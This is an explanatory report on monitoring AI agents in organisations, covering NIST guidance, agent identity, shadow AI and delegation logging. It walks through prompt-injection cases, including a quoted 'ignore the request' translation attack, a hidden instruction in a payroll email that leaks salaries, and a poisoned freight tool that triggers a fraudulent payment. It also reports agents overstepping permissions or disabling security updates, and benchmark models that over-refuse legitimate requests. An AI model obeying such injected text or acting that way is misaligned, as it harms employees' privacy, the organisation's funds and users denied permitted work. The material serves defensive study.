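# Continuous security monitoring of AI agents and their infrastructure in organisations

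## What is continuous monitoring, and what is there to monitor in an AI agent?

Continuous security monitoring is the practice of observing and assessing computer systems often enough to support decisions about their security, instead of relying on occasional audits. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to pursue a goal. Companies and public bodies now let agents read internal documents, query databases, change records and send email, often with little human involvement. Their security teams have to monitor the agents, the data the agents reach and the machines they run on, starting from methods much older than agents.

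### Monitoring before agents

The usual definition of continuous monitoring comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), commonly known as SP 800-137, defines it as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" so that an organisation can make decisions about risk. A vulnerability is a weakness an attacker could exploit, and a threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system.

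"Continuous" is slightly misleading. Dempsey and colleagues explain in a footnote that it means often enough to support decisions, and that data is always collected at discrete intervals, however short. Checking every aspect of every safeguard at all times would be impractical, so an organisation sets a frequency for each measurement, anywhere from yearly to daily, inspects samples where it cannot inspect everything, and changes the schedule when its systems or the threats change.

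US agencies relied on periodic security reviews before they adopted continuous monitoring. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, required them to review the security controls (technical or procedural safeguards) on their systems. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required at least one assessment a year. A senior official also had to authorise each system to operate. The initial decision rested on evidence from one point in time, but the system and its attackers kept changing. Dempsey and colleagues proposed continuous monitoring to keep that evidence, and therefore the authorisation, up to date.

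Their example is an equipment inventory, which staff compare with what is actually on the network. If the two don't match, staff look for the cause, which might be a neglected procedure, a faulty tool or an attack in progress. Then they correct the list, retrain people or disconnect the stray device. A more accurate list makes it easier to install security updates everywhere they are needed.

TaoSecurity's *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009), a blog post about the draft of an earlier NIST publication, objected that checking safeguards is different from looking for attackers, and that only the second makes a difference against modern adversaries. The 2011 definition does include threats, though much of the publication concerns whether controls work. AI agents need both control monitoring, such as confirming that an agent's permissions match the approved list, and threat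 monitoring, such as noticing that somebody is repeatedly sending it malicious documents. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* still lists SP 800-137 as a resource for its monitoring step, and NIST has since published a separate report on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST AI 800-4.

A large organisation usually has most of the following in place before its first agent arrives:

- A security operations centre is the team, often on duty around the clock, that reads alerts, investigates them and starts the response.
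- Security information and event management software, or SIEM, gathers logs from many systems, links related entries and raises alerts. Its sources can be as different as an email server and a door-badge reader.
- Endpoint detection software runs on laptops and servers. It records which programs start and what they do, and it can stop a suspicious one.
- Data loss prevention tools look for sensitive data in storage, in use and in transit, and report or block it when it is about to leave the organisation.
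- Access management systems control accounts, credentials and permissions, and report events such as failed logins.
- Vulnerability scanners examine machines and applications for known flaws and out-of-date software.
- Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, to find out how far a real intruder could get.

These tools work better together. Dempsey and colleagues recommend matching scan results with logs, because an alert about an attack means more when a scan shows that the target has the flaw being attacked. They also warn that dashboards can give a false sense of security and that people still have to interpret what the tools find. Most of these tools were designed around human users and fixed programs, so they fit agents badly in places.

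### The parts of an agent

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion distinguishes agents from scripted workflows. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes a scripted workflow as one in which a developer writes out the sequence of steps and calls on a model at fixed points. With an agent, the developer writes the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps.

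Five parts of an AI agent matter for security. The model produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to other programs. The harness is the program around the model that passes it information and executes the actions it chooses. (Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* instead uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under.) Tools are the services the agent can use, such as a database or a mailbox. Memory is whatever the system keeps from one step or session to the next. Credentials are the keys and tokens that make other systems accept the agent's requests.

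In an invented example, a company has a human-resources agent that answers staff questions, reads policies and personnel files, books leave and emails an outside payroll provider. An employee asks it for leave from Monday 5 October to Friday 16 October.

The harness combines the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes and the employee's message into an input for the model. The model responds with a tool call to search the leave policy. The harness checks that the rules permit this call, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. Next the model requests the employee's personnel file. The personnel database releases it because the request carries a valid credential, and the database has no other way to check whether the request is sensible. The file shows eight days of leave remaining, and the employee has asked for ten working days,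 so the model drafts an answer offering eight days paid and two unpaid. The employee agrees. The model then makes two more tool calls, one to book the leave and one to email the payroll provider the employee's name, staff number and two days of unpaid absence. Finally, the harness stores a record of the task.

This routine office task took four tool calls. Two read internal information and two changed something outside the agent, one of them by sending personal data out of the company. Nobody wrote the sequence down in advance, and if the employee had had ten days left, the agent might never have sent the payroll email.

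The harness deserves as much attention as the model. Liu recounts an early demonstration in which running GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, in an iterative loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored without one. If the surrounding program can change performance that much, a security review of the model alone reveals little about the deployed agent. The harness also determines what evidence is kept. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks many harnesses replace older material with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, notes that the original messages can be recovered only if they were stored. Anthropic keeps a separate log of each session, and the harness adds every event to it.

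The same account shows why the location of credentials matters. In Anthropic's first design, code written by the model ran in the same container (a walled-off software environment) as the credentials. An attacker who could get the model to read that environment could take the credentials and start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the credentials out of the code's reach. For many tools, they now sit in a vault, and an intermediary program fetches them and makes the call, so neither the generated code nor the harness handles them.

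### Prompt injection and least privilege

Anthropic was referring there to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) introduced the name and reported an experiment by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and output "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so.

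This was a harmless trick in 2022, because the model could only produce text. Its cause has proved hard to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the trick with an older attack on databases, where an intruder types a command into a field meant for data. Developers can reliably stop the database attack by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything it has received, whoever wrote it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve them for interview.

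An attack on the human-resources agent could arrive in ordinary correspondence. Suppose a criminal takes over a mailbox at the payroll provider and replies to one of the agent's emails. The reply contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach the salary records of the whole sales department to the agent's next message. The criminal has no account at the company but doesn't need one, because the agent can already open the files and send the email.

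*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants were trying hard, so these rates do not estimate how often an average malicious email succeeds. But even a 0.5% success rate offers poor protection against an attacker who can keep sending emails.

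Newer models have replaced those in the competition. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this finding. It also describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that this model resists most published attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for the method.

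David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection and advises them to limit what a deceived model can do. The main principle is least privilege, which long predates AI and means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. David C also passes on a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose information it is processing has.

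That rule would cut off the human-resources agent's access to personnel files whenever it opened an email from outside. This would stop the attack on the salary records but also hinder legitimate work, because answering a payroll query often means reading the query and the file together. The company could split the job between two agents with limited communication between them, though this would be less convenient. Even then, one of them would still need to send pay data to the provider as part of the job. Least privilege reduces the damage a deceived agent can do, and monitoring has to deal with misuse of the access that remains.

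### The four objects of monitoring

A security team responsible for this agent has four things to keep track of.

One thing to monitor is the data the agent reaches: which personnel files it opens, at whose request, and what then leaves the company. Another is the infrastructure, meaning the servers, the harness, the connections to tools and the credential store. CAISI notes that agent systems share familiar flaws with other software, for instance in how they check identities.

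The agent's behaviour is a separate thing to monitor, because an agent can do harm even when its infrastructure is sound and there is no attacker. CAISI lists this among the new risks, and the guidance from ASD's ACSC illustrates it with an agent whose goal is to keep a system running and which therefore disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent may have permission for each action it takes in such a case, so the guidance advises operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, as well as its inputs and outputs.

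Finally, organisations can monitor the weaknesses that testing reveals. Testers can try the hidden instruction in the payroll email before a criminal does, whereas the other three kinds of monitoring mostly record what has already happened.

The salary attack shows why none of these is enough alone. Suppose it succeeds, and the records of forty sales staff go out by email. The data loss prevention tool detects the pay data but lets it through, because the payroll provider's address is approved and receives pay data every month. The record of the agent's behaviour shows that it opened forty personnel files while handling one person's leave request. An analyst who sees this knows that something is wrong but not why. The model may have made a mistake, somebody may have tampered with the email tool, or the instruction may have come from outside. To choose between these explanations, the analyst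 needs the text that the agent read, as well as infrastructure records that show whether anyone altered the tool or the log itself.

The team can then present the same email to a copy of the agent to find out how often the attack works and whether a proposed fix stops it. Without the live record, the testers would have been guessing which attacks to try. They also need to know what data the agent can reach, since an injection that exposes people's salaries through this agent would be only a nuisance in one that reads just the holiday policy. Knowing this also helps the infrastructure team decide which servers to repair first.

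## Why do established security practices fit agents badly?

Security teams developed their methods for employees and fixed programs. They assume that they can approve someone's access once and review it yearly, that a request from an authorised account reflects what its owner wants, and that data stays separate from instructions. They also assume that a program behaves the same way whenever it gets the same input, that people work slowly enough for others to supervise them, and that a security test stays valid until the next release. These assumptions were always approximations, but agents make all six less reliable. A scenario in the guidance that the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued in May 2026 shows several of them failing together.

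### A compromised tool and a clean log

In an illustrative scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at installation. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments through it without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action came from the trusted agent's account.

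The agencies don't specify the tool or the attacker's requests, so suppose the tool looks up delivery dates at a freight company. The agent asks when an order of office chairs will arrive. The reply gives a date and adds that the chair supplier has changed banks, that the contract needs the new account number, and that an invoice for €48,000 is overdue. The harness puts this reply into the model's input, as it does with every tool result. The model then requests a change to the contract, followed by a payment. Both go through because the agent has permission to make them, even though the freight tool never had access to the payment system and the attacker never stole a password.

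### The confused deputy

Security researchers call the agent in this scenario a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority manages to misuse. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Customers could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

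Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using to open a given file. He favoured replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer held one for the billing file.

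The procurement agent also acts for two parties, the company and whoever wrote the text it is reading. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a model produces its tool calls from everything in its input at once. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which developers can't fix the way they can fix a classical confused deputy.

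Confusion can occur without hidden text or an attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database and asks an agent that can open it to list everyone's salary. The database checks only the agent's permission, not the employee's, so it releases the salaries.

Established security practices fit agents badly because agents divide up a job that conventional software keeps together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. The credential the service receives isn't enough to establish whose authority is behind it.

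### What the standard tools would record

If the company had set up all the usual security tools properly, they would collect plenty of evidence about the €48,000 payment.

| Tool | What it would record | Why it would raise no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Access management | Successful requests from the agent's account | The credential is valid and its permissions cover each action |
| SIEM | Matching entries from the contract and payment systems | There are no failed logins or unfamiliar addresses to link together |
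| Endpoint detection | The harness running and connecting to its usual services | No new or suspicious program starts |
| Data loss prevention | Payment details going to the bank | The agent sends the bank payment details every day |
| Vulnerability scanner | Company machines with current software | The freight company's systems are outside the scan, and a model's openness to injected text has no patch to look for |
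| Penetration testing | A report on the system as it was months ago | Nobody had compromised the tool then |

The log entries would be accurate, too. For sensitive data, the widely used safeguards from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) call for logs with the event source, date, username, timestamp, and source and destination addresses, plus anything else that could help an investigation. None of the named fields would show that a sentence from a freight company had prompted the payment. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) finds the same weakness in more detailed system-level tracing, which follows the calls between programs but provides little to connect them with the agent's reasons for making them.

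The company might still discover the payment. Many finance departments have someone phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before changing its bank details. This works because the check doesn't go through the account that made the request. The new bank account might also stand out against a record of the agent's normal behaviour, if the company keeps one.

### Access and intention

The company in the scenario checked the agent's permissions only at the start, which falls short even of conventional practice. CIS asks organisations to review access rights at least once a year and service accounts, which programs use, every quarter. More frequent reviews would help find excessive permissions, but they wouldn't have stopped the chair payment, because the agent was supposed to have access to payments. Approving that access in January doesn't establish that a payment to a particular bank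 account in June is legitimate.

Some systems add to the problem by reusing old permission decisions. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions when it starts up and keeps using the result. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then reach account functions that should require a new check each time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a related case, in which permission is withdrawn partway through a long task. The withdrawal has to interrupt the agents already at work, because they passed their check at the start.

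Toolkits for building agents often don't check individual actions. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the amount or the payee, against a policy. In one experiment, LangChain executed a scripted model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. A fixed check outside the model blocked the same request because the account wasn't on an approved list. Because the output was scripted, the experiment shows a gap in the toolkit, but not how often a real model would make such a request.

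Slow reviews can also lead teams to skip approval. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some of their organisations put work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. Some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

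The assumption about intention fails in a different way. Tools that detect misused accounts mostly look for signs that the wrong person is using one, such as a login from an unfamiliar place. A deceived agent gives no such sign because the right program is using the right account. Dishonest employees have always posed this problem, but an agent lets them use permissions they were never given. The agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

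Models do not yet reliably judge for themselves whether a requester is entitled to what they ask for. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair began with the same request, but company records made it permissible in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, an agent had to complete the permitted task and do nothing forbidden in the other. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time and refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 59.3%, never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it read protected records before checking whether it was allowed to.

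Zhao and Lin used earlier model results to choose hard tasks, so these rates do not estimate how often office agents go wrong in daily use. For monitoring, the kind of error matters more than the rate. Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reads. In one example, an accounts-payable agent opens a supplier's confidential bank record while it is still looking up the payment policy. It then finds that the supplier has failed verification and correctly refuses to pay, so anyone who reviewed only payments would count this as a success.

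On 12 separate tasks involving protected records, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time without help. With a short checklist of conditions to confirm, all four passed at least 97% of the time. The checklist is a simple way to reduce honest mistakes, but it doesn't address the freight company's message, because Zhao and Lin treated company records as trustworthy and left injected instructions out of the test.

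### Instructions and repeatability

Many older defences depend on separating data from instructions, and language models lack that separation. An email filter, for instance, can remove an attachment that contains a program. The freight company's reply contained no program, yet it still led to a payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools which return information to a model can also send it arbitrary instructions.

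As David C advises, a filter also shouldn't rely on a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In a test that supports this, Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injected instructions with ones that presented the same dangerous action as a step in the user's task. The model GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials with the crude version and in all of them with the disguised one. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A filter built to catch only the crude version would have missed the more effective one.

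Security teams also assume that the same input produces the same behaviour, which lets them reproduce an incident and confirm a repair. AlSayyad and colleagues argue that existing audit tools depend on this, and on programs having a limited set of possible actions. Neither is true of agents. The Five Eyes agencies point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models choose words partly at random and other material in the input may have changed.

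Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a comment submitted to NIST, reports that AI agents behaved inconsistently from run to run and failed after minor changes to their input, even with no attacker involved. It draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that standard accuracy scores hide this inconsistency. They ran more than 500 benchmark evaluations on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were available by early 2026. Newer models are more capable, but the Princeton researchers found that consistency had improved little while other aspects of reliability got better, so greater capability alone may not solve this.

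Passing a security test once proves little about whether an agent is safe. Suppose a hidden instruction deceives an agent in 1 of every 200 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 100 times has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of never seeing it work.

### Speed and testing

CIS recommends reviewing audit logs for signs of trouble at least once a week, and most large organisations also have automatic alerts. Weekly review can be enough when an intruder spends weeks exploring a network by hand, but an agent can read a message, change a contract and approve a payment before an analyst opens the logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that the tools they call may run outside the area being monitored.

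The violations that Zhao and Lin recorded leave even less time to intervene. Four in five of the premature reads happened at the agent's first step, so a supervisor watching the screen would have seen the confidential record only after it was open. Approving every step in advance would solve this but remove much of the reason for using an agent, so people can realistically approve only a few selected actions. Automatic checks have to cover the rest, and they can be fast enough. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built one that took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, far less than the model takes to produce a request.

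The last assumption is about how long a test result stays valid. The payment card industry's security standard requires an internal penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The corresponding CIS safeguard, which myctrl.tools reproduces, also sets a minimum of one test a year. So older practice allowed for systems that change between yearly tests, but it relied on somebody noticing the change. That was reasonable when a change meant a new release with a date and a version number.

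An agent can change without a new software release. The model's provider may update it, a colleague may edit a tool's description, or the agent may save a note that alters how it handles the next task. Few companies would list any of these as a significant change to an application. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from an online tracker of agent reliability, recommends repeating evaluations regularly to detect "silent degradation", an unannounced decline.

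### Do agents need a security discipline of their own?

The agencies that devised the procurement scenario want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", because such systems run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats. Two trade press articles make a similar argument. In *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, Hale (2026) argues for reframing what security teams already know. In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

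The research provides considerable support for this view. Hardy described the confused deputy decades before language models, and Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new. Dantuluri and Sundi found that three of four common agent frameworks did nothing by default to confine a deceived agent. The researchers fixed this with established techniques, using a program of about 160 lines that gives each agent a short-lived token covering only its current task. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent with a conventional shared credential could perform all of them, while one with a restricted token could perform 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi's company sells a product based on the same principles, though these results come from a separate small program.

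On the other side, Mark McClain, chief executive of the identity-software company SailPoint, argues in SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) that traditional administration is insufficient and that organisations must verify agents' actions in real time. McClain has an obvious commercial interest in this view. Two of the remedies in the same report, temporary access in place of standing permissions and a human owner for every agent, extend existing identity management. The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Five Eyes agencies themselves concede that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer to agents, and that tools and standards are still immature.

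The agencies have the stronger argument about how to organise agent security. A separate team for agents would need the same logs, accounts and network controls as the existing security team, and an attack like the one through the freight tool would cross the boundary between the two teams' responsibilities. But placing agents within an existing framework doesn't make the existing controls work on them.

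Several practices carry over with little change. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another. It would keep an attacker who controlled the customer-support agent away from the agents that handle billing and refunds. Least privilege matters more than before, because a deceived agent can misuse whatever access it has. The harness, tools and servers still need patching, even though no patch removes prompt injection. An incident response plan still needs named people who can disable an account and recover a payment, and they need to rehearse it.

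Other practices need to be redesigned. Besides reviewing access, organisations have to check each consequential action, and their audit logs have to link an action to the person and the text that led to it. Security teams need ways to detect when an account's rightful holder misuses it, and criteria other than release dates for deciding when to repeat a test. Human supervisors need to decide in advance which actions must wait for their approval.

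Redesigning a control can also mean redesigning the agent's job. If the procurement agent's task is only to ask for a delivery date, a restricted token will block the €48,000 payment. If its task is to settle the chair supplier's invoice, the token has to allow a payment, and the company needs a separate list of approved bank accounts to stop the money going to the wrong account. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing a model produces may feed into such a list, even indirectly. An agent that registers new suppliers and updates their bank details would break this rule every day, so the company would have to give that work back to a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the procurement agent.

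## How does an organisation know which agents it has and for whom they act?

A security team can restrict, watch or test an agent only if it knows that the agent exists. The procurement agent in the last section had an installation date and one review of its permissions, but many agents have neither because an employee just starts using them. The team therefore first needs an inventory that lists each agent in use, its owner, its credentials and the data it can reach.

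### How agents arrive unrecorded

Technology that staff use without the IT department's approval has long been called shadow IT. Agents add to it in at least four ways.

In the simplest form of shadow AI, an employee signs up for an AI service with a personal account and pastes in company documents or connects the service to a work mailbox. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of people who regularly used AI for work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer.

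Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex run on the employee's computer, where they can execute commands with that person's permissions. Many also start small helper programs that connect them to files or databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Some employees write their own agents, which can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer or product name.

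Agents also come with software the company has already approved. Claude Desktop, for instance, includes an agent mode called Cowork, so a company that approved the program for chat may have an agent too. In a related case, Canale and Soulis's detection program found traces of GitHub's command-line agent on a machine where nobody had installed it. The folder it had found belonged to a version of GitHub Copilot built into the code editor.

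Agents create other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that operators can't always see when an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of its task. An agent may also leave behind a scheduled script that calls a model, and that script can create more tools.

Canale and Soulis describe this growth with an equation in which X is the number of unapproved tools. Each month a share δ of them disappears because the organisation removes them or people abandon them. A share φ can create other tools, and each tool in that share creates σ new ones a month. The next month's total is (1 − δ + σφ)X, plus any tools that employees' own agents have created. The total levels off if σφ is smaller than δ, but if σφ is larger, it grows exponentially, whatever the size of the company.

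In Canale and Soulis's illustration, each employee who uses an agent adds half a tool a month, and existing tools add new ones at a rate of 10% a month. The total grows without limit if the company removes 5% of its tools a month, but settles at ten tools per employee if it removes 15%. They chose these numbers to show how the equation behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ. The model is a good argument for finding and removing unapproved tools, but it is not evidence that any company's tools are multiplying exponentially.

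### Four ways to look for agents

When an employee connects an outside service to a work account, the login system usually issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets the service act within set limits without learning the employee's password. Administrators can list these access grants and see what each one permits, so they are the best evidence of what data an outside agent can reach. But the list doesn't distinguish an agent from a calendar app. It also omits agents that never ask for a grant, such as one that runs under an employee's own login or uses an API key, a fixed string that gives access to anyone who has it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes both arrangements as common.

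An organisation can look for agents in its network records, using web gateways that compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 entries, but its software can't discover an application that isn't listed. A gateway also can't distinguish an approved program from an unapproved script when both call the same model provider. It misses laptops that connect from outside the company network without a company proxy, and models that run entirely on a laptop. It can also miss agents that reach a model through a relay, an intermediary whose web address doesn't indicate a connection to AI.

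Scanning devices for installed software finds commercial and other packaged products but misses home-made scripts. Scanning for suspicious behaviour instead causes false alarms, because a script that contacts a remote service and runs commands may be an agent or a developer's automation. Canale and Soulis call an agent and an automation script that behave alike "behavioural twins". Their Windows scanner, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of AI models.

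Agent Detector was tested five times on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins of agents. A simple rule based on behaviour caught 9 of the 12 agents but flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught every agent in at least three of the five runs. In separate trials, it missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an undeclared relay and one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop.

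This was a small test on one computer, and Canale and Soulis corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results. The synthetic agents were unusually easy to find because most kept a connection open throughout. An agent that connected only intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans during a working day would have about a 96% chance of finding such an agent at least once (1 − (2/3)^8). Hourly scanning is therefore much more likely to find an assistant that somebody uses all day than a script that runs briefly at night. Continuous records of program launches and network lookups could catch the script, but Canale and Soulis did not test them.

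Invoices and expense claims can reveal an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud and leaves nothing on a laptop. But they arrive late and omit free accounts, local models and features included in an existing licence. One API key on an invoice may also serve a dozen agents. If the company buys through an aggregator, which resells models from many providers, the invoice may not show which provider's model the company is using.

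The methods work best when staff compare their results. If an invoice from a model provider matches no entry in the inventory, staff have reason to ask the department that paid it about it. Even together, the four methods would miss a free-to-use agent on an employee's home computer unless it connected to a company account.

### An agent with a borrowed login

Finding an agent doesn't establish who is responsible for what it does. Take the human-resources agent from the first section, and suppose that an HR officer called Okafor set it up with her own login. An employee called Lind asks it for leave, and the agent opens Lind's personnel file. The database writes this line:

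```
2026-09-14 10:32:07  user=m.okafor  action=read
record=personnel/4471  result=allowed
```

Neither the agent nor Lind appears in the line, so it would be identical if Okafor had opened the file herself. If the hidden instruction in the payroll email then led the agent to open the files of forty sales employees, the log would contain forty more lines like this one, and Okafor would be the obvious suspect. Blocking the account would stop the agent but also lock her out.

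### Giving the agent its own identity

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. It helps to be clear what that identity belongs to. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority someone has delegated to it. The company might run twenty copies of the HR agent at once, all with the same model and configuration. An analyst investigating one leave request needs to know which copy handled it.

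Each copy then needs a credential, preferably one that expires quickly. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, can provide one without storing a password in a file. When a copy starts, a separate program on the same machine checks details such as the system account it runs under and the software image it came from. If these match the expected values, the copy receives a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this confirms the program's identity but not what it is about to do.

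A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The company can also require proof of possession, meaning that the agent signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

A registry records every agent, its approved role and its owner. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. The organisation then needs to find an owner for each unlisted agent or shut it down. It should also cancel any credentials that still work for listed agents that are no longer running.

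But the denial rule can't stop an agent that uses Okafor's login, because the login identifies it to the database as a valid employee. An organisation with a registry therefore still needs to search for unrecorded agents.

The last piece is a record of the person for whom the agent is acting. Otsuka and colleagues describe an exchange in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token to a login server. The server returns a new token that identifies the user and the agent separately, in fields called "sub" (subject) and "act" (actor). With this arrangement, the database could write:

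```
2026-09-14 10:32:07  sub=j.lind  act=hr-agent  instance=7f3a
task=leave-8812  scope=personnel.read:4471  expires=10:37
action=read  record=personnel/4471  result=allowed
```

An analyst can now see that copy 7f3a of the HR agent opened the file for Lind's leave request. The token also lasts only five minutes and covers only file 4471, so the database would refuse a request for the sales employees' files. If the company had given the agent a token for all personnel files, the database would allow that request, and the log would show who opened the files only after the agent had read them.

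### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the HR agent passes the task of emailing the payroll provider to a payroll agent. This creates a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority passed, which here runs from Lind to the HR agent to the payroll agent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a log format for such a handover. It includes the identities of both agents, the permissions used, the outcome, and identifiers that link the payroll agent's task to the HR agent's and to the original request. Without those links, an investigator would have to match the two agents' records by time, which is unreliable if the company handles hundreds of leave requests a day.

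Existing tokens can record the chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording the chain does not limit the authority passed along it. Authority should shrink at each step, so that the payroll agent can send Lind's leave dates but can't open the personnel file. The nested fields neither calculate nor enforce that reduction. A token that permits both reading documents and sending email also contains no rule against combining the two to send a confidential document outside the organisation, which is how the salary attack works.

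Developers can write such limits themselves within one company, but this is harder across companies. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain verify the chain back to the original person, and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. One service's "payroll.write" may allow more than another's "finance.update", and a program can't determine from the names which is narrower. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to forbid agents from starting unapproved delegations unless these have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

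### NIST's identity project

NIST has begun work on practical guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The centre's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project with five areas of interest: distinguishing agents from people, controlling what agents may do, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions under their own identities, and tracking where their prompts and data come from.

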